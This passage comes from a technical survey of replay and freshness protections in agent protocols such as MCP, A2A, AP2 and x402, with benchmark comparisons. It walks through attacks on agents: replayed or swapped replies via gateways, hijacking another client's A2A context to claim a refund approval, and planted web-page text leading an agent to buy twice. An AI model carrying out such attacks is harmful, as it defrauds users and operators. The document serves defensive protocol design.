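| Method | Signature | MAC | MAC |
| What it covers | Digest of the whole message, nonce, timestamp and sender's credential identifier | Message content, tied to the server's identity | Message, nonce, timestamp and optional sender name |
| Link from a response to its request | Request identifier only | None specified | None beyond what the message contains |
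| Maximum age | 300 seconds, plus 60 for clock skew | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Nonce memory | At least 360 seconds | 1,000 nonces per server | 10,000 nonces |

Only Sharif's design lets a third agent check a result later, because the other two use MACs. Maloyan and Namiot don't list exactly which fields their MAC covers. If an implementation left the nonce and timestamp out of the MAC, a carrier could replace both and replay the message indefinitely.

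None of the designs puts a digest of the request into the response. Suppose two clients of the test service each send a request with the identifier 2, one about the release branch and the other about the main branch, and a carrier swaps the replies. With MCPS, each client would accept the wrong reply, because its signature is valid, its nonce is new to that client, and it is only seconds old. The clients could prevent this by using long random request identifiers. Because the signature covers the identifier, the identifier would then work as a challenge, and nobody could have signed the reply before the client chose it. Sharif also defines an optional field that ties a signature to one encrypted connection, but this fails if there is a gateway between client and server.

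ATTESTMCP's memory is enough for

1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 messages a second

from one server. Maloyan and Namiot don't specify whether the client then drops old nonces or refuses new messages, the choice that Section 3 described. At 100 messages a second, dropping nonces would let a carrier replay messages between 10 and 30 seconds old, and refusing messages would lose two thirds of the genuine ones. A single agent rarely needs 33 results a second from one server, but a large team of agents behind one client might.

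Microsoft's defaults happen to give the same rate, since 10,000 nonces divided by 300 seconds is about 33 a second. When the cache exceeds its limit, the specification recommends immediately deleting nonces older than the five-minute window. At 100 messages a second, this leaves 30,000 nonces, three times the limit. The cache stays safe as long as the computer has enough memory and nobody enforces the limit by deleting newer nonces. Sharif also requires a maximum size, with the least recently used nonces deleted as a last resort, which again lets an attacker replay messages that are still within the window.

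The three designs reject timestamps that are too old, but none sets an explicit limit on future timestamps. A receiver that counts a nonce's age from its arrival can therefore delete the nonce too early, as in Section 3. If the sender's clock is an hour fast, a carrier can replay the message for most of an hour. A limit on future timestamps would cut that period to the permitted skew.

Developers who follow the published steps literally could introduce another fault. Both Sharif and Microsoft look up the nonce, check the signature, and then store the nonce. Unless the final step is atomic, two copies of a message that arrive together can both be accepted, as in Section 3.

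Microsoft's formula for the MAC has a subtler problem. The text calls for a separator between the fields, but the formula simply joins them:

payload + nonce + timestamp + sender name

Without a separator between the payload and the nonce, a carrier can move the first character of the nonce to the end of the payload. The joined text stays the same, so the MAC is still valid, but the shortened nonce isn't in the cache. A strict JSON parser rejects the payload because of the stray character after its closing bracket, but a lenient one ignores the character, and the request is carried out again. Like Syverson's attack on the Yahalom variant, this depends on a program that doesn't check formats strictly. Putting a fixed separator between the fields, or the length of each field before it, prevents the attack.

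Sharif's draft also covers the revocation of credentials, which it calls passports. An authority publishes a signed list of revoked passports with the time the list last changed. The list has no expiry time, so it is open to a freeze attack. The alternative is a signed status reply for one passport, which includes the time of the check so that the client can reject old replies.

The July release affects MCPS because MCPS clients and servers agree to use signatures during the handshake that the release removed. An updated version of MCPS would have to move this agreement into individual requests. The March version of the draft was due to expire on 14 September 2026.

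Nobody has yet shown how well these designs stop replays in practice. Maloyan and Namiot reported that ATTESTMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% over 847 scenarios, but those attacks used malicious instructions in tool results, resources and prompts rather than replays. Their timing results are more relevant, as they found that looking up and storing a nonce took a median of 0.1 milliseconds, out of 2.4 to 8.3 milliseconds for the whole extension.

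### The National Security Agency's advice

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) is based on the November 2025 version of the protocol. It notes that the protocol relies on *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them, but has no rules for refreshing them, revoking them or controlling their reuse. It warns that this can lead to message replay and the unauthorised reuse of valid sessions. Somebody who steals a token can use it to send new requests, so they don't need to replay old ones.

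The July release removed sessions, so an attacker can no longer steal a session identifier. It also tied each client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Neither change stops a thief from using a stolen token at the server that accepts it. The protocol leaves idempotency to client developers, and the NSA also warned that they may overlook it.

The agency recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay-protection data to the JSON messages to guard against delayed or repeated messages. It also advises developers to bind requests cryptographically to their time and context. Together these measures would provide recency, single acceptance and binding. The guidance doesn't set a window or a size for the nonce memory, so two systems that follow it could still refuse each other's messages.

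The NSA's advice on logs is useful for detecting replays afterwards. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a digest of the result. If each signed result contains a new nonce, no two calls should have results with the same digest, so a repeated digest means a replay or a cached copy. Without nonces, a repeated digest could also come from two honest results that happen to be identical, such as two weather reports.

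One of the agency's examples is a demonstration against the messaging service WhatsApp, in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The user had approved only the first description, so the approval was out of date. Sharif's draft addresses this by having clients store a digest of each tool's definition. If the digest changes, the client warns the user or rejects the tool, depending on its settings.

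*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) lists agent identity, security for businesses and a hardened web transport among the priorities for future releases. Signed messages could enter the core specification with the March 2027 release at the earliest. Until then, developers who need them have to agree on a format with the operator of each server they use.

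## What agent-to-agent, HTTP-signature and payment protocols guarantee

The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to its tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent hand a whole task to another agent, perhaps one that a different company runs. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over governing it two months later. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines version 1.0.

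In A2A, a *client agent* sends a *message* to a *remote agent*. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a *task*, works on it in the background and delivers the results as *artifacts*. A *context* groups related messages and tasks into one conversation.

### Signed cards and unsigned messages

Before its first message, the client reads the remote agent's *Agent Card*, a JSON document that lists the agent's address, skills and login methods. The publisher can sign the card, and clients should check the signature if there is one. The card has no field for an issue or expiry date, so an old card can pass this check for as long as clients trust the key that signed it.

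If agent B's operator moves the refund service to a new address and later gives up the old one, a carrier can keep showing clients the old card. Whoever has since acquired the old address will then receive those clients' refund requests. The version number on the card is the agent's, so the operator may not raise it when only the address changes.

A2A messages have less protection than cards. Each message has a sender-created `messageId`, a role (user or agent) and content, and can also include a context and a task. It has no field for a signature, a nonce or a time. A2A relies on the encrypted connection and each request's credentials to establish identity, so a gateway at one end of that connection can store, repeat or rewrite messages, just as it can with tool results.

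Two agents can agree on an extension that adds signed fields. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages, for example, can each be sent as one part of an A2A message, but the signature doesn't protect the other parts.

### Message and task identifiers

In A2A, reading or cancelling a task is idempotent. Sending a message may not be, because the protocol allows the remote agent to detect duplicates by `messageId` but doesn't require it.

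Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund $120 and gives the message the identifier m-1. B opens a task and pays, but the reply is lost, so A sends the same message again. If B stores message identifiers, it can return the first task; otherwise it opens a second task and pays again. A can't tell in advance which will happen, because the Agent Card's standard list of capabilities has no entry for duplicate detection.

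An agent that does check for duplicates has to settle several details itself. The rules on duplicates don't specify how long to remember an identifier or what to do if the same identifier arrives with different content, which Jena and Dalal's draft settles for idempotency keys. They also don't require the client to reuse the identifier on a retry. B also can't assume that different clients use different identifiers. The specification suggests long random values, but its examples include "msg-1" and "msg-2", and a sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation uses "msg-91". If B looks up the identifier without the client's name, it may mistake one client's new request for another's retry.

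In A2A, the remote agent creates the identifier for each new task, and the client can't choose it. This gives some protection against replay, because A2A rejects messages that name a finished task. While a task is open, an old answer can still be mistaken for a new one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | B asks within the task, "Refund $120 for the lamp?" |
| 10:01 | Alice's agent answers "yes" and names the task |
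| 10:02 | B pays and asks, "Refund $60 for the shade as well?" |
| 10:03 | A queue delivers the 10:01 message again |
| 10:03 | B reads "yes" as the answer to its new question and pays $60 |

The message names the right task but not the question it answers. This is a replay within one run, and Syverson pointed out that checking which run a message belongs to can't detect it. B can prevent it by remembering each `messageId`, and Alice's agent can help by naming the refund in its answer ("yes, refund $120 for the lamp"). Both measures work against a faulty queue, but stopping a malicious gateway would take a signature, because the gateway could write its own "yes".

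A2A makes a lost reply easier to recover from than the Model Context Protocol does, because a client can list its tasks. Agent A can ask B for every task whose status has changed since 14:40 and look for m-1 in the history of each. If A finds m-1, it knows which task to follow. Otherwise A still can't tell whether B received it, because A2A doesn't require remote agents to keep every message in the history.

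### Status times and push notifications

A task's status can include a timestamp that records when the remote agent set that status. The field is optional, although the rules for listing tasks require agents to sort by it. Like the `lastModified` note in the Model Context Protocol, it gives the time of the last change, not the time of the reply. If a task has been "working" since 10:00, genuine replies at 10:05 and 17:00 both have the timestamp 10:00. A copy of the 10:05 reply that arrives at 17:00 therefore looks exactly like the genuine 17:00 reply.

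A task that has completed, failed, or been cancelled or rejected accepts no more messages, so its stored status stays correct. Its result may still be out of date. For example, a completed task can contain a "passed" test report for code that has since changed. Artifacts have no time field of their own.

For long tasks, the client can give the remote agent a *webhook*, a web address where the agent sends *push notifications*. The agent must attempt delivery at least once and may retry, so the specification warns that duplicates may occur and advises clients to process notifications idempotently. One passage also requires clients to check that each notification is for a task they expect, but the security chapter only recommends this check.

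The remote agent authenticates itself with credentials that the client supplied earlier, such as a secret token. The specification recommends a separate token for each notification address, which limits the damage if one leaks. But the token doesn't change between notifications or depend on their content, so anyone who has seen one notification can replay it or forge a different one.

Notifications have no identifier either. A client can recognise a second "completed" notification by remembering which tasks it has already handled. Repeated artifacts are harder to detect because an agent can send an artifact in pieces, with a flag that tells the client to append each piece to what it has. Suppose B sends a list of refunds in three pieces, and the connection breaks after the second piece arrives but before the client acknowledges it. B sends the piece again, the client appends it again, and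 the refunds on it count twice. The pieces have no sequence numbers, so the client can't distinguish a repeated piece from a new one with the same content.

The receiver is safer if it treats a notification only as a signal that something has changed and fetches the task from B over an authenticated connection. A duplicate then causes one extra request, and a forged notification or a delayed "working" that arrives after "completed" does no harm.

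The project's guide, *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, makes the receiving service responsible for authenticating the caller and confirming that the notification is relevant, for example by checking the token. If the client has to act on the notification itself, the two sides can agree on stronger proof, such as a new JSON Web Token that B signs for each notification, with an issue time, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a digest of the content. Without the digest, a carrier could take the token from one notification and attach it to another.

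### Reused context identifiers

Attackers can also reuse a conversation instead of a message. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) searched the A2A specification for attacks that work even if every party follows the rules and enables every optional protection. It used language models to turn the text into 929 structured statements, then used these to build a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. After its own checks, the software proposed 16 attacks. Manual review removed one duplicate and four that existing rules prevent, leaving 11.

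One of these attacks exploits the A2A context identifier, which a remote agent may use to keep a conversation's history, including preferences, business data and earlier approvals. A task belongs to the client that created it, but A2A records no owner for a context, so any client that can log in and knows the identifier can start a new task in somebody else's conversation.

Suppose Alice's agent tells agent B, in context X, that a manager has approved refunds on order 81. Another client logs in under its own name and sends B a new message in context X: "Pay the approved refund to this account." B's model reads the whole conversation and may treat the approval as belonging to the new client. A nonce or timestamp wouldn't help, because the attacker's message is new. The attack succeeds when B fails to bind the approval to the client it was meant for.

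The attacker first has to learn the identifier. A long random value is practically impossible to guess, but the identifier appears in messages, status updates and notifications, so gateways and logs may hold copies. There is also some disagreement about whether the specification's access rules cover contexts. The specification requires servers to check authorisation on every request and to limit results to what the caller may access. Because it mentions "tasks and other resources", a cautious developer would apply these rules to contexts too. Lotfi and colleagues read the mandatory rules as covering only operations on tasks, and note that A2A expressly lets a client start a new task in an existing context.

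Their remedy is to record each context's creator as its owner and refuse anyone the owner hasn't admitted. They tested it with Alloy, a program that searches small models of a system for rule violations. Alloy found an attack on A2A's existing protections but found none when the ownership rule was added.

A related problem arises when credentials pass through a chain of agents. Suppose a user's agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which needs a password or token for another service. C's request reaches the user through B and A without identifying who made it. If B is malicious, it can keep the credential the user supplies and use it after the task has ended. Lotfi and colleagues recommend credentials that name the service they are for and work only with the holder's private key, so B can't use a copy. They reported both problems to the A2A maintainers and are working with them on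 changes to the specification.

Three more of the 11 findings involve time:

- A stream of task updates can continue after the client has lost its access rights.
- Clients that use a task at the same moment can cause a gap between check and use, as in Section 6.
- A task that is waiting for input has no time limit. The researchers classify this as a way to tie up a service, but it also means that an agent may accept Friday's answer to Monday's question.

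None of the 11 is a plain message replay. This is weak evidence about replay, because the researchers considered only attackers who log in and follow the protocol, and did not analyze the security of the connection.

### Signed web requests

RFC 9421, the standard for signing web requests, leaves it to each application to decide which time and nonce fields are mandatory, how old a request may be and how long the receiver remembers nonces. A set of such decisions is called a *profile*. Several agent schemes supply one:

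- *Web Bot Auth* lets websites recognise automated visitors.
- Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets shops recognise agents that buy on somebody's behalf.
- The *Agent Network Protocol* connects agents that identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, names for which the owner publishes the matching public keys.

The Agent Network Protocol adds a time window and a nonce cache to the standard, according to Ghosh, and states that authentication alone does not imply business authority. Ghosh represents all three schemes with one model receiver, which applies these rules:

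1. It checks the sender's signature over the request's method, its target address and a digest of its body.
2. It refuses the request if its timestamp falls outside a window of 300 seconds.
3. It refuses the request if the nonce is in its cache, and otherwise stores the nonce.

Suppose agent A signs a request to agent B at 14:40 for a refund on a missing lamp. B rejects a copy that arrives at 14:42 because it has already seen the nonce, and a copy that arrives at 14:50 because it is too old. If a carrier sends the request to another shop, the signature check fails because the target address no longer matches. B can therefore tell that a message is recent, that it has not been accepted before, and that the signature belongs to this request, though it is tied to the task only as far as the body names it. B cannot tell whether the customer has found the lamp since A signed the request.

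Each signed item prevents a specific misuse. Without the digest, a carrier could change $120 to $200 in the body. The target address matters most for website visitors such as crawlers. A dishonest site that receives a signed request from a well-known crawler could forward the signature to a second site before it expires and impersonate the crawler there. The second site has never seen the nonce, so it can detect the forwarding only by checking the signed address.

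A website that receives 10,000 signed requests a second has to store three million nonces to cover a 300-second window, and all its data centres have to share them. The site could reasonably store nonces only for requests that change something, such as a checkout, because a repeated request to read a page does little harm.

The model covers only requests. If A wants to know that B's reply is new, B has to sign the reply too, using the `req` flag to tie it to A's request.

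### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the FIDO Alliance now looks after, deals with purchases. Its central document is the *mandate*, a signed credential that records who authorised a purchase, under which conditions and until when. Suppose Alice signs an *open mandate* for running shoes at up to $150 until Friday, and it names her agent's public key. A shop that follows Ghosh's model of AP2 version 0.2 then checks:

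1. who signed the open mandate, and whether it has expired
2. whether the purchase meets Alice's conditions
3. whether the agent holds the key that the mandate names
4. the *checkout mandate*, which covers this particular purchase
5. a short proof that the agent signs for this occasion, which contains an audience (the shop), a nonce and an issue time

The audience field stops a carrier from using the proof at another shop, and the issue time lets the shop refuse an old proof. The nonce lets the shop recognise a repeated proof if the shop has stored the nonce. If the shop chose the nonce, the nonce also shows that the agent signed after the shop's request. AP2 therefore separates a credential that lasts for days from a proof that lasts for minutes, as Kerberos does.

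None of these checks tracks how often the agent has used the open mandate. Suppose planted text in a web page leads Alice's agent to buy shoes at two shops on the same day. The agent signs a separate proof for each shop, with the right audience and a new nonce, so both shops' checks pass. A party that sees both payments, such as the card issuer, has to enforce any limit on the total. AP2 0.2 also doesn't cover delegation between agents, so it can't express the chain from Alice to A to C in Section 5.

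Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* uses similar mandates. An issuer, such as a bank, also certifies the key with which the person signs.

### Nonces spent on a blockchain

x402 is a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in 2025. Its name comes from the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". A purchase goes like this:

1. An agent requests something that costs money, such as a weather forecast.
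2. The server answers with status 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server, or a service that acts for it, submits the authorisation to the token's *contract*, a program on a blockchain that records how much of the token everybody owns.

On Ethereum and compatible blockchains, the usual format for the authorisation is an Ethereum standard called EIP-3009. The agent signs the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time, an end time and a random 32-byte nonce. The contract pays only if

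validAfter < now < validBefore

and if this payer hasn't used the nonce before. Here *now* is the time of the current block, so the seller's clock doesn't affect the decision. The contract marks the nonce as used in the same transaction that moves the money, and either both happen or neither does.

The contract's record avoids the replay cache failures described in Section 3. Every copy of the seller's program checks the same record, a restart doesn't erase it, and the contract doesn't delete old entries to save space, so the seller doesn't need its own record to avoid charging twice. The signature also covers the contract's address and the blockchain's ID number, so nobody can collect the same payment again on a different chain.

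Under EIP-3009, a contract can let the payer withdraw an authorisation by marking its unused nonce as spent without moving any money. The same contract executes the payment, so once it has recorded the cancellation, it rejects every copy of the authorisation. The payment may still go through before the cancellation is recorded.

But the contract protects only the payment. The signed fields don't say what the agent is buying, so an authorisation for 10 cents to the weather service fits any 10-cent product that the service sells. The seller also has to choose when to deliver:

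| Order of events | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The seller delivers, then collects the payment | Two copies of a request arrive together at different servers. Both find the nonce unspent and deliver, and only one can collect |
| The seller collects the payment, then delivers | The connection breaks before the forecast arrives. The agent repeats the request, but the nonce is spent and the contract refuses it |

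The seller can solve this by collecting payment first and saving the forecast, with the payer's address and the nonce as an idempotency key. When the agent repeats the request with the same authorisation, the seller returns the saved forecast. The seller therefore needs a record, but if it loses that record, the buyer loses one forecast and doesn't pay twice. An agent that signs a new authorisation for every retry loses this protection, because the contract treats each authorisation as a separate payment.

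### Fifty replays in the PCM-Lies benchmark

Ghosh compared several of these protocols in PCM-Lies, the 926-message benchmark from Section 1. The messages come from a signing service that recorded real events: downloads from a local web server, file writes, approvals by named people, and test suites that passed, failed, or passed and later failed. The program that generated each message recorded whether its statement was true, so the labels don't depend on any receiver's verdict.

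The 712 lies fall into 16 classes, including invented events, forged records, widened permissions, deceptive spellings and 50 replays. The other 214 messages are controls: 83 ordinary honest messages, 60 honest messages without their evidence, 36 true reports supported only by the agent's own word, and 35 true statements in an unusual form, such as an internet address in hexadecimal.

Two independently written programs checked the 926 messages by the rules of Proof-Carrying Messages and agreed on all of them. The baselines were a receiver that checks nothing, which Ghosh calls plain A2A, and one that checks only the signing service's signature. Six other receivers model existing protocols.

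| Receiver | Lies accepted (of 712) | Replays accepted (of 50) | Stale evidence accepted (of 10) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 50 | 10 | 83 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | 50 | 10 | 83 |
| uAgents | 702 | 40 | 10 | 83 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 682 | 20 | 10 | 83 |
| Signature check alone | 643 | 50 | 10 | 83 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | 50 | 10 | 83 |
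| Verifiable Intent | 509 | 36 | 10 | 67 |
| AP2 | 504 | 36 | 10 | 67 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | 0 | 10 | 69 |

uAgents is a toolkit for building agents from the company Fetch.ai, and SCITT is a standard for recording signed statements in a log that nobody can rewrite. The signature check alone let all 50 replays through, as one would expect if the messages are genuine. Signing the Agent Card made no difference to any figure. In these tests the liar is the sender, whose card is genuine, and the messages are unsigned.

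The replays come in five kinds, and the table shows how many of each four of the receivers accepted.

| What the receiver gets | Number | Plain A2A | uAgents | RFC 9421 with replay checks | Proof-Carrying Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce it has just accepted, or a message from outside the 300-second window | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A message for another receiver | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
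| A message it accepted before a restart | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A message below the floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

uAgents signs the name of the receiver, which stops messages that were meant for somebody else. It keeps no record of nonces. It has an expiry field, but the field limits how long the sender waits for a reply and not how long the message is valid.

The RFC 9421 model failed after restarts because Ghosh assumed that it keeps nonces in memory. The standard doesn't require that, and a receiver that writes each nonce to disk would reject those ten. "Below the floor" refers to the rule from Section 3 that a receiver with a full nonce list rejects a sender's older messages. The RFC 9421 model has no such rule, but it wouldn't need one if its cache had room for every nonce in the window. The gap between 20 and 0 therefore comes from how the receivers store nonces, and an operator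 could close it without changing the signature format.

The figure of 50 for plain A2A is also a worst case, because a remote agent that stores `messageId` values would detect an exact repeat. A carrier could avoid detection by changing the identifier, which nothing protects.

AP2 accepted 36 of the 50 replays. Thirty of the 50 concern tests, downloads or files, which have no mandate, so an AP2 receiver has nothing to check and lets them through. AP2 refused 14 of the other 20, which concern approvals and permissions. That figure may overstate its protection against replay, because the benchmark's model of AP2 refused 63 false approvals only because the messages lacked values that it needed, and some of the 14 may be among them. AP2 and Verifiable Intent also refused 16 honest messages each. Eight were permissions that one agent had passed to another, and eight lacked the approved values.

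Ghosh also tried a receiver that accepts a message only if AP2, SCITT and the RFC 9421 model all accept it. It accepted 365 lies, including 18 of the 20 replays that came after a restart or below the floor. AP2 alone accepted 504. The combination can't reject every lie because none of the three protocols ties a statement to a record that somebody other than the sender wrote.

All nine receivers in the table accepted the ten messages with stale evidence described in Section 1, which cite real records that match their summary of the log. These ten belong to a class of 40 lies about outdated proof. Proof-Carrying Messages caught the other 30, which combined an old signed summary with later records.

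Ghosh wrote down four predictions before the first run, and two of them failed. These were that no lie would get through and that the receiver would find at least 99% of well-supported honest claims proven. The receiver found 76 of 78 proven, because two downloads returned "404 Not Found" and the log recorded them as failures although the agent had reached the server. Ghosh correctly predicted that agents' own reports would never count as proof and that the two checking programs would agree.

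The benchmark also showed that an earlier draft of the protocol did not bind an approval to the exact request it was given for. A person had approved a $5 refund, and the sender asked for $50 and cited that approval. The receiver accepted six lies of this type. The approval was real, but the draft left receivers to compare the amounts, and this receiver acted on the verdict without doing so. A claim can now state that the approval covers the exact request, and a request format that requires an approval counts only such claims.

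These results need some caution because Ghosh designed the winning protocol, chose the classes of lies, and added the six models after seeing the results for Proof-Carrying Messages. The models follow the published specifications and leave out the encrypted connection. Two of the five kinds of replay, those outside the window and those below the floor, were added to the benchmark after the first run. The counts show which checks each design lacks, not how often deployed agents accept replays.

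### Replays in real software

Neither PCM-Lies nor *A2ABreak* attacked a deployed agent, but researchers have documented related faults in real software. As described earlier, Project Veraison's verifier accepted an old quote from Sokolov, and a Model Context Protocol software kit misdirected responses. In both cases the message was genuine, but the software failed to compare it with the current session or request.

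Reports of attacks probably understate the problem, because a replay leaves almost the same traces as a retry. Suppose an operator finds two identical refund messages in an A2A log, 40 seconds apart. Agent A may have sent the second after a timeout, or a gateway may have repeated the first. The messages are unsigned and have no time field, so the operator has to ask A for its log. If A signed each attempt with a new nonce, the operator could tell the two cases apart, because only a replay would have the same nonce as the first message.

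Developers can test an agent for replay by sending it a valid message, then resending the same bytes immediately, after a restart, after the freshness window has closed, and to a second agent that trusts the same signer. They can repeat the test after the agent has received enough other messages to fill its replay cache. The test is also worth running on webhooks, because senders repeat notifications in normal operation.

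### The protocols compared

The table lists what each protocol provides for the four freshness properties, with the Model Context Protocol from Section 7 for comparison. The RFC 9421 row assumes a profile with replay checks, and the AP2 row follows Ghosh's model of version 0.2.

| Protocol | Recency | Single acceptance | Binding | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0, messages | Nothing | Remote agent may check `messageId` | Unsigned task and context identifiers | Final task states stay true |
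| A2A 1.0, push notifications | Optional status time, unsigned | Left to the client | Token and task identifier | Client can fetch the task |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026, tool calls and results | Nothing | Nothing | Unsigned request identifier | Optional "last modified" note |
| uAgents | Nothing | Nothing | Signature covers the receiver | Nothing |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | Time window | Nonce cache | Signature covers method, address and body | Nothing |
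| AP2 | Issue time of the agent's proof | Nonce, if the shop remembers it | Shop, purchase and agent's key | Expiry of the mandate |
| x402 with EIP-3009 | Start and end times | Contract spends the nonce | Payer, payee and amount, but not the product | Payer can cancel an unused authorisation |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 300-second window | Nonce list, floor and restart rule | Sender, receiver, request and chain of permissions | Left to the receiver |
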